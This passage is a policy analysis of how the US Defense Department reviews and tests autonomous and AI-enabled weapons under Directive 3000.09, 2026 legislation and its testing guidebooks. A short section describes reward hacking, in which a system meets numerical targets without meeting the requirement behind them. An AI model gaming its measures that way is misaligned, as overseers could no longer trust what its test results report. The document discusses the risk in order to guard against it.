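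The original directive had a ten-year term. When it ended, the Pentagon mainly wanted to make the text clearer, according to Lawfare. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version bans no particular weapon. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

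The directive requires developmental and operational testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, however the department buys it. It also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. An exemption from this review does not remove the testing requirement.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to its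 target.

Suppose the small attack drone picks out armoured vehicles and a soldier approves each strike on a screen. The drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the army lets it strike without the soldier's approval, it becomes autonomous and needs both senior approvals, although its model and error rate are the same. The extra review makes sense if the soldier was catching some of the model's mistakes. But the drone still counts as semi-autonomous when the soldier has only eight seconds to decide and may catch very few of them.

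The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel
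- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a typical defensive case, because no sailor could approve each shot in time. Limiting targets to materiel does not fully protect people, since equipment can have people inside. If the gun misidentifies an airliner as a missile, it could kill everyone aboard, so testers have to check for that error even though no senior reviewer will ask about it.

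The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions or anything that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The exclusion of non-weapons probably matters more for machine learning. Software such as the Maven Smart System recommends targets to a headquarters but fires nothing itself, so the directive may not cover it even if commanders strike most of those targets.

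### What the reviewers must verify

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Approval is also required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group supports the approvers, with staff from their offices, the general counsel, the CDAO, the Joint Staff and DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, but the director of DOT&E is not an approver.

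Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. Experiments and exercises don't count, but sending a prototype to war does.

The table groups the reviewers' checks by subject and marks which ones a test can settle.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over force | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably let them exercise it | Trials with real operators, plus a judgement about what level is "appropriate" |
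| Ending attacks as intended | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks its operator | No separate item | Tests, once someone sets the limits in numbers |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for its use account for it | No separate item | Tests can measure errors; how many are acceptable is a judgement |
| Failures and interference | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections and a monitoring regime are in place | Tests of the protections; inspection of the monitoring plan |
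| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly | Documents at first, test results later |
| Operators' understanding | No separate item | Controls are easy to understand, and training covers the weapon's limits | Trials with typical users; inspection of the training |
| AI ethical principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them | Mostly a judgement about documents |
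| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review | A legal judgement |

Reviewers judge mostly documents before development, because there is usually no finished weapon to test. Test results can carry much more weight before fielding.

The requirement that attacks end as intended is the easiest to test. A commander might confine a drone to an area five kilometres square for 20 minutes. Testers can fly it, jam its radio, blow it off course and record whether it attacks outside the area or after time runs out. If it makes no such attack in 59 independent flights, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it makes one in fewer than 5 per cent of flights under those conditions.

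The directive doesn't specify whether 5 per cent is good enough. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as intended and is robust enough to minimise failures. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding risk by never engaging targets. This definition is sensible, because a drone that never fires is useless, but it leaves officials to set the pass mark. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

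The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as open-ended, and the United States meant it to be. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. This is a fair reason not to set a single level for all weapons, but a weaker reason not to set one for each weapon, which testers need for the particular weapon they are testing.

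Risk to non-targets is a separate item in the review before development but not in the review before fielding, when test results could provide the most evidence about it. The general duty to test still covers this risk, because the directive counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement. But the fielding list does not require reviewers to compare the drone's measured error rate for civilian trucks with a limit. A programme that wants this comparison has to put the limit in its own test plan.

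The Department of Defense also wrote the five AI ethical principles into the directive and required AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. This gives the principles a firmer basis for weapons than the 2020 memorandum alone. The research under secretary and the CDAO were to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", which suggests that in 2023 the department did not think they were testable as written.

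### Retesting after changes

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ", so that it falls outside the original approval. Smaller changes made after initial operational testing still require tests to show that critical safety features have not degraded.

The retesting rules rely partly on describing the weapon as a set of operating states. The drone might have four: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A table called a state transition matrix records which moves between states are possible. If a software update lets the drone go straight from returning to attacking, the table changes, and DOT&E may order a new operational test of the whole weapon. It may also order tests of any new or revised state.

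This works well for software that engineers write as explicit rules. But retraining the drone's recognition model can change which vehicles the drone attacks without changing any of the four states or the transitions between them. The general rule that any change needs "appropriate" testing has to cover this case, and the directive lets DOT&E and the armed service that owns the weapon decide what is appropriate.

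Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon rapidly using new data, and quick updates leave little time for retesting. When contractors retrained Maven's models overnight for Ukraine, there was no time for a full set of flight trials between versions. Testers could instead run each new version on a stored set of several thousand images, which a computer can do quickly. The images would have to stay hidden from the contractor.

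### The waiver and the missing record

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials involved in the two reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver applies to the senior review and its list of checks but not to the separate section on testing, so a weapon with a waiver still has to go through verification and realistic trials. This protection is weaker in practice because the three approvers no longer have to confirm before fielding that the tests took place and were good enough.

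There are no public figures for how many weapons have gone through the senior review, how many the reviewers refused or how often a deputy secretary granted a waiver. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon for deployment, and notes that no reports contradict this. The department has not said so directly. Some projects, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon.

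Even a published count of reviews would be hard to interpret. A low number might mean that the department builds few autonomous weapons, or that programmes design weapons to require a person's approval partly to avoid the review. Without knowing what reviewers asked for and refused, outsiders can't judge whether the process has ever improved a weapon's testing.

### The dispute over definitions

Much of the disagreement about the directive comes from the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which depends partly on what the military intends. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, and the company has marketed them as supervised by an operator. In a 2023 interview, however, its chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security observes that, on that account, the military runs what could be an autonomous weapon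 as a semi-autonomous one.

Testing can show what the drone's software is able to do, but not how a commander will later use it. The directive tries to address this by forbidding commanders to use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without authorization. Testers could add some protection by checking whether a unit in the field can switch off the drone's approval step. If the unit can, it would be prudent to test the drone with and without that step, regardless of its official classification.

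The phrase "specific target group" causes a related problem. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones would still count as semi-autonomous if they then hunted for the tanks one by one.

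If the tanks can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres, an area of more than 500 square kilometres. The commander chose a visible formation, but the drones would be searching a district that may contain other armoured vehicles, including ambulances. Testing the drones against a formation that stays together would provide very little evidence of how well they would search such a district.

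Just Security recommends keeping the directive's basic categories and clarifying such cases. It also recommends that the department decide how to classify AI that plans operations, since autonomy may increasingly lie in the network that connects weapons rather than in any single weapon. Clearer definitions would help testers, but testers still couldn't measure intention. It would be safer to decide which weapons need the review by what they can do with their installed software, but many weapons that soldiers use under close control would then need senior approval.

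### Memorandum 11 and the overdue revision

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the department to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The first revision had come more than ten years after the original directive.

No reliable public report shows that the department had issued the new text by early December 2026, though it could have done so without an announcement. Just Security reported in late July that the revision was still pending. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) described the department's plans for a new headquarters for drones and robots in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, but did not mention a revised directive. The 2023 text is the latest publicly known version, so it is too early to say how the revision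 affects testing.

The memorandum gives some indication of what the revised directive may require, because the new text has to fit a policy that all national security AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with law and government policy. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which testers can check much as they check whether the drone stops on command. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. This is more demanding than the 2023 directive, under which tests check that AI is robust "according to design requirements". If the revision adopts the broader meaning, testers would have to fly a desert drone in snow, for example.

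But the memorandum also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it doesn't mention the five ethical principles. It says testing should assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI. These are mostly network-security concerns, and a drone could score well on all five while mistaking buses for troop carriers if its designers never specified the difference. The requirement to obey the law still applies, but someone would have to turn it into tests. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to rights and laws.

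Other parts of the memorandum could improve testing. They required defence and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI within 120 days, and called for a plan that includes an AI test range. Officials would publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

### The 2026 bills

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed wanted to put the review into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), copies many of the directive's checks but changes who makes them and when. The research under secretary would review a weapon before prototyping or formal development, and again, in consultation with the vice chairman, before fielding. The policy under secretary would lose approval power. Each verification would last three years, and weapons that the directive had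 exempted or approved would need verification under the bill unless it also exempted them.

The bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so the drone's recognition model would probably need review even if a soldier approved every strike. This would close a large gap in the directive.

The bill's biggest change to testing is that the director of DOT&E would have to "ensure" that each covered system works as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, however the department bought it. At present, DOT&E approves test plans only for major programmes and others that the department puts under DOT&E oversight. Most of the twelve duties the bill lists under this heading come from the directive, including analysis of unexpected behaviour, checks that operators can turn functions on and off, trials of rapid reprogramming, and retesting after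 changes.

Parts of the bill are weakly drafted. It defines "levels of human judgment" as two levels of risk, one for weapons that pose little or no danger to life if they fail and one for those that pose moderate to high danger. Nearly every lethal weapon would fall into the higher level, but the bill doesn't specify how much judgment that level requires. The twelve test duties also include no error rates or confidence levels, so "sufficiently robust" would be as vague in law as it is in the directive.

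The bill's exceptions are also broad. It would exempt operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from both its review and its test duties, whereas the directive exempts them only from the review. Another exception covers weapons that no person continuously monitors. The secretary would have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days for objections. This rule could be useful because testers can make the comparison it requires. They could run the supervised and unsupervised versions through the same trials and count the wrongful attacks by each.

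According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee put language that largely follows this bill into its annual defence bill in June, and added parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee's text would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could provide evidence about rare harms that testers can't get from trials, since a mistake that happens once in 10,000 sightings may occur in service long before it does on a test range. The House committee's version was less specific and required the Pentagon to update its own directive.

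The House passed its defence authorization bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, when the bill was not yet law. That text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on DOT&E's deputy directors and annual reports, regional test hubs, an alternative test pathway for designated programmes, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers still had differences.

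### Faster approval or tests fixed by law

Supporters of faster approval argue that the military buys weapons more slowly than the technology changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to address this (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A November memo on counter-drone weapons also aims to reform lengthy approval processes (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Delay can also carry ethical risks. If a review holds back a better recognition model for six months, troops keep using the old one, which may kill more civilians, and soldiers may die waiting for a defence against drones. Early use under close supervision also produces evidence that test ranges cannot. Test requirements written into law may become outdated, while the department can revise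 a directive as it learns more.

The case for putting test criteria into law rests on that same flexibility. A department under pressure to field weapons can weaken its own directive, waive it or interpret it loosely. Because the directive is not a statute, the waiver board in Hegseth's January strategy could probably set it aside. Removing a statutory duty would require Congress's agreement. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' defence bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's policy power. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include such guardrails. The Coons-Reed bill would also require a yearly report to Congress until 2037, which could give lawmakers a regular account of the reviews.

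Speed is a much better argument for cutting back the senior signatures than for cutting back the tests. The three officials who read the file add no new data about the weapon, and Congress could let them decide faster, or let fewer of them decide, without dropping any tests. The tests do take significant time, though. The new command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027, ten months after the memo that set the date, and the test flights for the drone's limit on civilian vehicles would take about that long.

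More drones and test ranges would shorten this, but they cost money. The bills would make DOT&E responsible for many more systems, despite the proposed two-thirds cut to its budget. If Congress adds these duties without funding them, the office will have to rely largely on the programmes' own tests. The command that the Senate committee proposed would have its own special testing powers, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). Those powers could speed up trials, but they could also let the organisation that wants the drones judge whether they are ready.

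## Developmental testing guidance: the two 2025 guidebooks

Directive 3000.09 requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but it doesn't explain how testers should get it. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing published advice on this in two guidebooks. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February and deals mainly with learned models. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September and deals with military systems that act physically in the world without continuous human control.

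The AI guidebook applies to the small attack drone whether or not a soldier approves each strike, because the drone contains a learned model. The autonomy guidebook also applies if the drone finds and strikes targets on its own. That guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so only the AI guidebook is likely to help anyone testing software such as the Maven Smart System.

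### Why testers can't cover everything

The Department of Defense writes in the AI guidebook that comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible" for many AI components. The department uses the term to mean drawing reliable conclusions about all conditions from a limited number of tests, not running every possible case.

Ordinary systems also have sudden changes in performance. Aircraft behave differently near the speed of sound, and people on a voice link start to struggle as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Engineers know where these changes occur and can test more heavily around them. The department points out that for most machine learning, no theory predicts where the equivalent changes are. They may also occur anywhere, not just in extreme conditions. The drone might misread trucks at medium range in ordinary light, where a tester has no particular reason to look.

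Brittleness also makes results hard to reproduce. A second flight past the same truck never produces exactly the same pixels, so the model may give a different answer even though the testers changed nothing. Engineers also keep retraining models, which is why the department calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past".

The department doesn't extend this argument to AI that follows rules written by people. It regards such AI as ordinary software. If programmers hand-code the rule that keeps the drone inside its permitted area, standard software tests still work for that rule.

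### Average performance and the worst case

The department warns that design of experiments methods "tend to overestimate the predictability" of systems with learned models. These methods calculate their margin of error from the scatter of results at the tested points, so failures between those points don't widen it. Repeating the same tests would narrow the margin and make testers more confident in a wrong prediction.

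The department's remedy is to keep ordinary test designs for measuring average performance and use other methods to look for the worst case. Both are necessary because a model can have a smaller average error than another model but a larger worst error. Suppose two models estimate the distance between a target and the nearest civilian. Over 100 trials, model A is off by two metres 99 times and by 60 metres once, an average error of about 2.6 metres, while model B is off by five metres every time.

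| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.58 m | 5 m |
| Average squared error | 40 m² | 25 m² |
| Largest error | 60 m | 5 m |

Model A has the lower average error. Model B has the lower average squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, and the lower maximum error. A commander who uses the estimate to avoid killing bystanders would probably want model B. Developers can train a model to reduce its largest errors, but this usually raises the average error, so choosing what to minimise in training is partly an ethical decision. The department wants testers to find out what the developers chose and compare it with what the mission requires.

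Recognition models raise the same problem. Developers often grade them by F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision (the share of reported targets that are real) and recall (the share of real targets that the model reports). In a test with 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, a model that finds 95 tanks and reports five civilian vehicles as tanks has an F1 score of 0.950. A model that finds 90 tanks and reports no civilian vehicles as tanks scores 0.947. A contractor whose payment depended on F1 would deliver the first model, although its error rate on civilian vehicles is five in 1,000 and the drone's limit is one in 1,000.

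### Searching for the worst case

The Department of Defense recommends adversarial search to find failures "lurking between the design points". Testers act as an opponent and use each result to choose the next test. In an invented example, testers want to find a civilian truck that a drone's model scores above 0.8, the threshold for reporting a target. They vary the visibility, the camera angle and the truck's load, beginning with 20 scattered trials in a simulator. The highest score is 0.31, so they continue the search from the conditions of that trial.

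| Visibility | Camera angle | Load | Score | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 45° | tarpaulin | 0.31 | thicken the mist |
| 2,000 m | 45° | tarpaulin | 0.44 | thicken it again |
| 1,000 m | 45° | tarpaulin | 0.36 | go back to 2,000 m and lower the angle |
| 2,000 m | 35° | tarpaulin | 0.58 | lower the angle again |
| 2,000 m | 25° | tarpaulin | 0.71 | add a pole to the load |
| 2,000 m | 25° | tarpaulin and pole | 0.86 | stop: the model reports a target |

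The testers then vary the conditions around this failure to see how far it extends. They also restart the search from other starting points, because it may have stopped at a small peak and missed a higher one. Finally, they drive a real truck with a tarpaulin and a pole into real mist to check that the failure isn't a quirk of the simulator. Software can run the simulated part thousands of times without help.

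The search took 25 trials, while random testing would need hundreds for a good chance of hitting a small pocket of failures. The search worked because the score rose gradually as it approached the failures. If the score had stayed at 0.1 until the mist reached a particular density and then jumped to 0.9, earlier scores could not have guided the search. The method therefore depends on some smoothness in the model, though less than interpolation does.

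Search results also can't be read as error rates. If a search finds five failures in 10,000 trials, the drone won't necessarily make five mistakes in 10,000 sightings, because the search is designed to target conditions likely to cause failures. To estimate the error rate, testers still have to work out how often those conditions occur in use, such as how often trucks with poles drive through mist. Even if a search finds no failures, a better one might. Mathematical proofs can sometimes put a firm limit on the worst error, but so far they work mainly for fairly small networks.

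The larger weakness in the department's main remedy for worst-case failures is its dependence on simulation. The department notes that the existing search tools all assume testers have an accredited simulator, which is hard to get for a learned model. The guidebook also summarises testing frameworks from the CDAO, the department's AI office, which considered simulation not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

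### What testers do with the ethical principles

The Department of Defense connects traceability to two documents that it recommends developers write. A data card records where the training data came from, when and why they were collected, how the developers processed them, what their known limits are and what the labels mean. A model card describes the type of model, its intended uses and its known weaknesses. If the drone's data card shows that every picture of a civilian truck was taken in summer, testers know to begin by testing the drone in snow.

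The cards are useful and take little effort to produce, but they are the developer's own account. Testers can check a data card by analysing the data themselves, provided the contract gives them access.

Testers usually measure reliability as the time between breakdowns. This works for an engine, which wears out at a rate they can measure over several hundred hours, but software doesn't wear out. A model may misread trucks whenever there is mist and never in clear weather, so its average time between errors is of little use to a commander. The department asks for new measures of reliability but doesn't specify them. It also wants programmes to keep the whole history of a model's performance. For the drone, separate error rates for each kind of weather and terrain would be a reasonable start.

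Tests of governability are the most familiar kind. Testers look for ways to make the system misbehave, see whether operators notice, and measure how quickly they can stop it. Suppose an operator takes four seconds to notice that the drone has turned towards a bus and two seconds to react, and the radio and software need another second. At 30 metres a second, the drone covers 210 metres in that time. If it turns when it is 150 metres from the bus, the operator can't stop it in time, even if the stop button works perfectly.

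The department wants testers to check how well people monitor the system under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. The CDAO frameworks add that testers should assess training with ordinary troops, not engineers or hand-picked crews. The department considers governability "readily addressed by a properly designed test regime". That is about right for testing the stop command, but optimistic for testing the operator's performance. Elsewhere in the guidebook, the department acknowledges that measures of human-machine teamwork are still incomplete.

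The guidebook places accountability for using AI outside the tester's job. Testers describe a system's risks and limits, and leaders decide whether to use it and answer for the result. This makes sense because a test team has no authority over a strike. But commanders can only answer properly for risks they know about, so a test report that omits a risk, such as poor performance on misty mornings, weakens accountability too.

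The guidebook gives the least attention to the principle that AI should be equitable. It lists the department's ethical principles twice, both times including only the other four. It discusses bias mainly in the checks on training data, although the glossary describes avoiding unwanted bias as one of the principles. The department warns that bias against groups that the data don't identify is especially hard to detect. For example, if no label records how the people in an image are dressed, testers can't work out whether dress affects the error rate.

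The glossary defines unwanted bias as discrimination that the "stakeholders" of the application neither intend nor desire. Villagers under a drone's flight path have a stake in its errors, but a programme office is unlikely to consult them.

### Rewriting a vague requirement

The department wants testers involved when officials write a weapon's requirements, so that the testers can check whether each requirement can be tested and whether the programme can afford the test. It warns against comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans". That wording doesn't specify whether the weapon must match the best human or an average one, or whether the weapon's best or average performance counts.

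The department writes that expressing its ethical principles as testable quantities "will be challenging" and that measures for them are not well established. Under the 2023 directive, the under secretary for research and engineering was one of the officials responsible for turning the principles into testable requirements. The guidebook, which came from that under secretary's office, shows that the work was still unfinished two years later.

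The department also asks for the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to become "a testable hypothesis", but leaves the rewriting to others. A version for the drone might look like this, with invented pass marks:

| Measurable part | Pass mark | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | at least 20 seconds in 95% of engagements | timed flights |
| Awareness of the scene | operators correctly report whether people are near the target in 90% of cases | questions during simulated missions |
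| Resistance to wrong advice | operators reject 95% of planted false targets after four hours on shift | simulated missions |
| Use of good advice | operators approve 85% of genuine targets that the rules allow them to attack | the same missions |
| Ability to stop | the drone breaks off within two seconds of the order in 99% of attempts | flights with a weak radio link |

The fourth part prevents a unit from passing the third by rejecting everything. Testers can also now work out how much testing each part needs. For example, the third part requires 59 planted targets with no mistakes, or 93 with one, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers should spread these targets over many operators, because 93 trials with one soldier would mostly measure that soldier's performance.

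This is a big improvement, because almost any weapon could have passed under the original wording. But the parts cover only questions with known answers, so they leave out proportionality. Operators could pass all five tests and still approve strikes that most officers would consider disproportionate.

The word "appropriate" also allowed the standard to change with the situation. Twenty seconds is too long when a missile is coming in and may be too short over a crowded street. The 95 per cent pass mark means accepting that operators may approve one false target in 20, an ethical decision that is easy to mistake for an engineering detail.

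Once a contract includes numerical targets, people will also aim for the targets rather than the requirement behind them. A designer could meet a 20-second minimum review time by locking the "approve" button for that long, even if the operator is looking at something else. The Department of Defense describes a similar problem in training models, called reward hacking, and compares it to an office that gets sloppy work because it rewards staff for the number of forms they process. A programme can reduce this risk by keeping the original requirement next to the measurable criteria, so that reviewers still have to decide whether meeting the criteria satisfies it.

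Two other pieces of advice need care when the requirement is ethical. The department expects programmes to accept a shortfall against one threshold if better performance elsewhere means the mission still succeeds. This is sensible for speed and range, but a drone that attacks too many civilian vehicles can't make up for it by finding more tanks. Programmes should therefore state which limits must be met regardless of other performance. The department also warns that fixing evaluation criteria too early can get in the way of developing a model by trial and error. Programmes can reasonably leave an exact pass mark open for a while, but they should still include civilian vehicles in the list of things to measure.

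### Access to training data and models

Much of this advice depends on what the contractor hands over. Porter and colleagues had already found programmes refusing to tell testers how their systems made decisions, and ordinary contract wording makes it easy to refuse. The Department of Defense warns that standard clauses on "data" may not cover training data, and that those on "software" may not cover the learned model. The usual federal contracting rules also presume that the government won't want to pay for data. Buyers therefore have to ask for access before they sign the contract.

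The department argues that access to a model and information about its development can reduce the amount of testing. Testers can see from the training data which conditions it leaves out. The development history indicates how much the model's behaviour changes each time engineers retrain it. Instruments that record how the software reaches its decisions help testers predict what it will do in untested cases. Testers who have the model can calculate how changing each pixel affects its score, which can make the search for adversarial inputs much faster.

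This reasoning is plausible, but the department gives no figures for the savings. The savings are probably larger for finding failures than for measuring how often they happen. Even with access, testers still need 2,995 flawless trials to support the limit on civilian vehicles, unless officials accept other evidence in place of some trials.

The department suggests that programmes could invite bids with different levels of data sharing, while testers estimate how much faster or cheaper testing would be under each. If several programmes did this and later published the actual test costs, buyers would have a much better idea of what access to data is worth.

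Testers also need data that the developer hasn't used. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, and can reserve part of that for independent testers. The department expects government testers to insist on approving the independent set themselves. The set is hard to choose because a high score on images that closely resemble the training images is poor evidence about new conditions, but if the images are too different, the model fails and testers learn little about why. Researchers are still working on ways to measure the right degree of similarity.

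### Breaking down the mission and adding up the evidence

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook builds its testing process around the mission and the whole system. It states that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. This is hard to reconcile with the AI guidebook, which keeps accountability outside the tester's job. The two positions are compatible if commanders are accountable for the decision to use the system, and testers for finding hazards that commanders cannot see.

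The process starts with decomposition, or breaking the mission and the system into smaller parts. Planners might divide the drone's mission into flying to its assigned area, searching, recognising vehicles, checking for civilians, attacking and returning. They can then attach each ethical requirement to a task. For instance, the rule against attacking outside the area depends largely on navigation, so testers can check much of it without a tank present. Testing each task separately also makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause.

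The department then wants testers to repeat the tests as the system develops and combine the evidence. Combining it is hard because different parts can fail for the same reason. Suppose the drone's model mistakes one civilian bus in 100 for an armoured vehicle, and a second check with a heat camera misses one in ten of those mistakes. If the two failures are independent, one bus in 1,000 is still misidentified after both checks. If fog causes both failures, the rate could be close to one in 100. Testing the two parts separately wouldn't reveal the difference, so testers also need trials with the parts working together. The AI guidebook recommends joining components in stages, because parts that work well alone can interact in unexpected ways.

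The autonomy guidebook also recommends live, virtual and constructive testing. Live tests use real people and equipment, virtual tests use real people with simulated equipment, and constructive tests simulate both. The drone's testers might use constructive runs to show the model a million simulated trucks, virtual runs to see whether soldiers reject planted targets, and live flights to check the real aircraft. They can also mix the methods, for example by flying the real drone over an empty range and adding a simulated crowd to its camera feed to see how it behaves around civilians without endangering anyone.

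Testers need the live flights to show that the simulation is accurate, but a few flights can't show this for every condition. In the AI guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that the usual methods can't validate a simulation in conditions where there are no live data and the system may behave erratically. A million simulated flights in fog therefore deserve little weight until some real flights in fog have given similar results.

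The autonomy guidebook's methods also include task-based certification, which could let officials approve the drone as a spotter first, as Porter and colleagues suggested.

### What programmes have to do

Neither guidebook creates a legal duty. The Department of Defense writes that the autonomy guidebook "is not a directive", and it presents the AI guidebook as guidance too. A programme manager can ignore the advice to run an adversarial search without breaking a rule, though reviewers might still find the tests inadequate under Directive 3000.09. A programme can make any of the advice binding on a contractor by writing it into the contract.

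Besides the obligations in the directive, Instruction 5000.61 requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit the models and data that support defence processes and decisions. The department interprets this to include learned models and their training data. In February 2025, however, it acknowledged that nobody had yet issued official guidance on how to do this for training data or published procedures for learned models.

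The advice may also change. The department called the AI guidebook an initial release, planned to add material on generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and said it would consider merging the two guidebooks.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether such guidance, together with the rules for buying software, made clear enough to a programme office what it should do. They took two imaginary programmes through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's procedure for buying software in short cycles of development and delivery. One was a targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes.

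The existing guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, the guidance on testing was rated explicit, but only because supplementary material from the CDAO was counted. The guidance was rated partial in the other four areas: data, cybersecurity and traceability, management after fielding, and human oversight. For example, programmes didn't have to keep a record linking each software release to the data and model behind it. If the system chose a wrong target, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software attack, poisoned training data or a compromised model.

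The comparison is useful because both imaginary programmes follow the same procedure, so the gaps are probably due to the AI and not to general vagueness in the rules. But one person assigned all the ratings, and Lugo and Davis looked only at planning, not at real programmes. Their list of documents also leaves out both guidebooks. Including the AI guidebook, which sets out what a data card should contain, might have improved the rating for data. It wouldn't have resolved their main complaint, that programme offices have to find the relevant advice themselves and may fall back on ordinary software tests if they don't.

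They recommend a separate route for AI within the pathway, with a required annex on training data and stated triggers for retraining a model or withdrawing an update. Their most important finding for ethics is that the pathway has no fixed check, before development begins, that people will be able to supervise and override the system. For an autonomous weapon, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 should cover this. But the hypothetical targeting system only makes recommendations, so it would probably not need that review.

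## Operational and live-fire testing guidance: the 2024 manual

The Pentagon has binding rules for operational and live-fire testing, whereas its guidebooks for developmental testing are only advice. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets out how test organisations must evaluate AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, and supplements the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which applies to all kinds of systems. The instruction requires trained operators to use a production-standard system under realistic conditions, including extreme ones. The manual adds procedures for learned models and makes the five AI ethical principles part of the evaluation.

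### Which systems the manual covers

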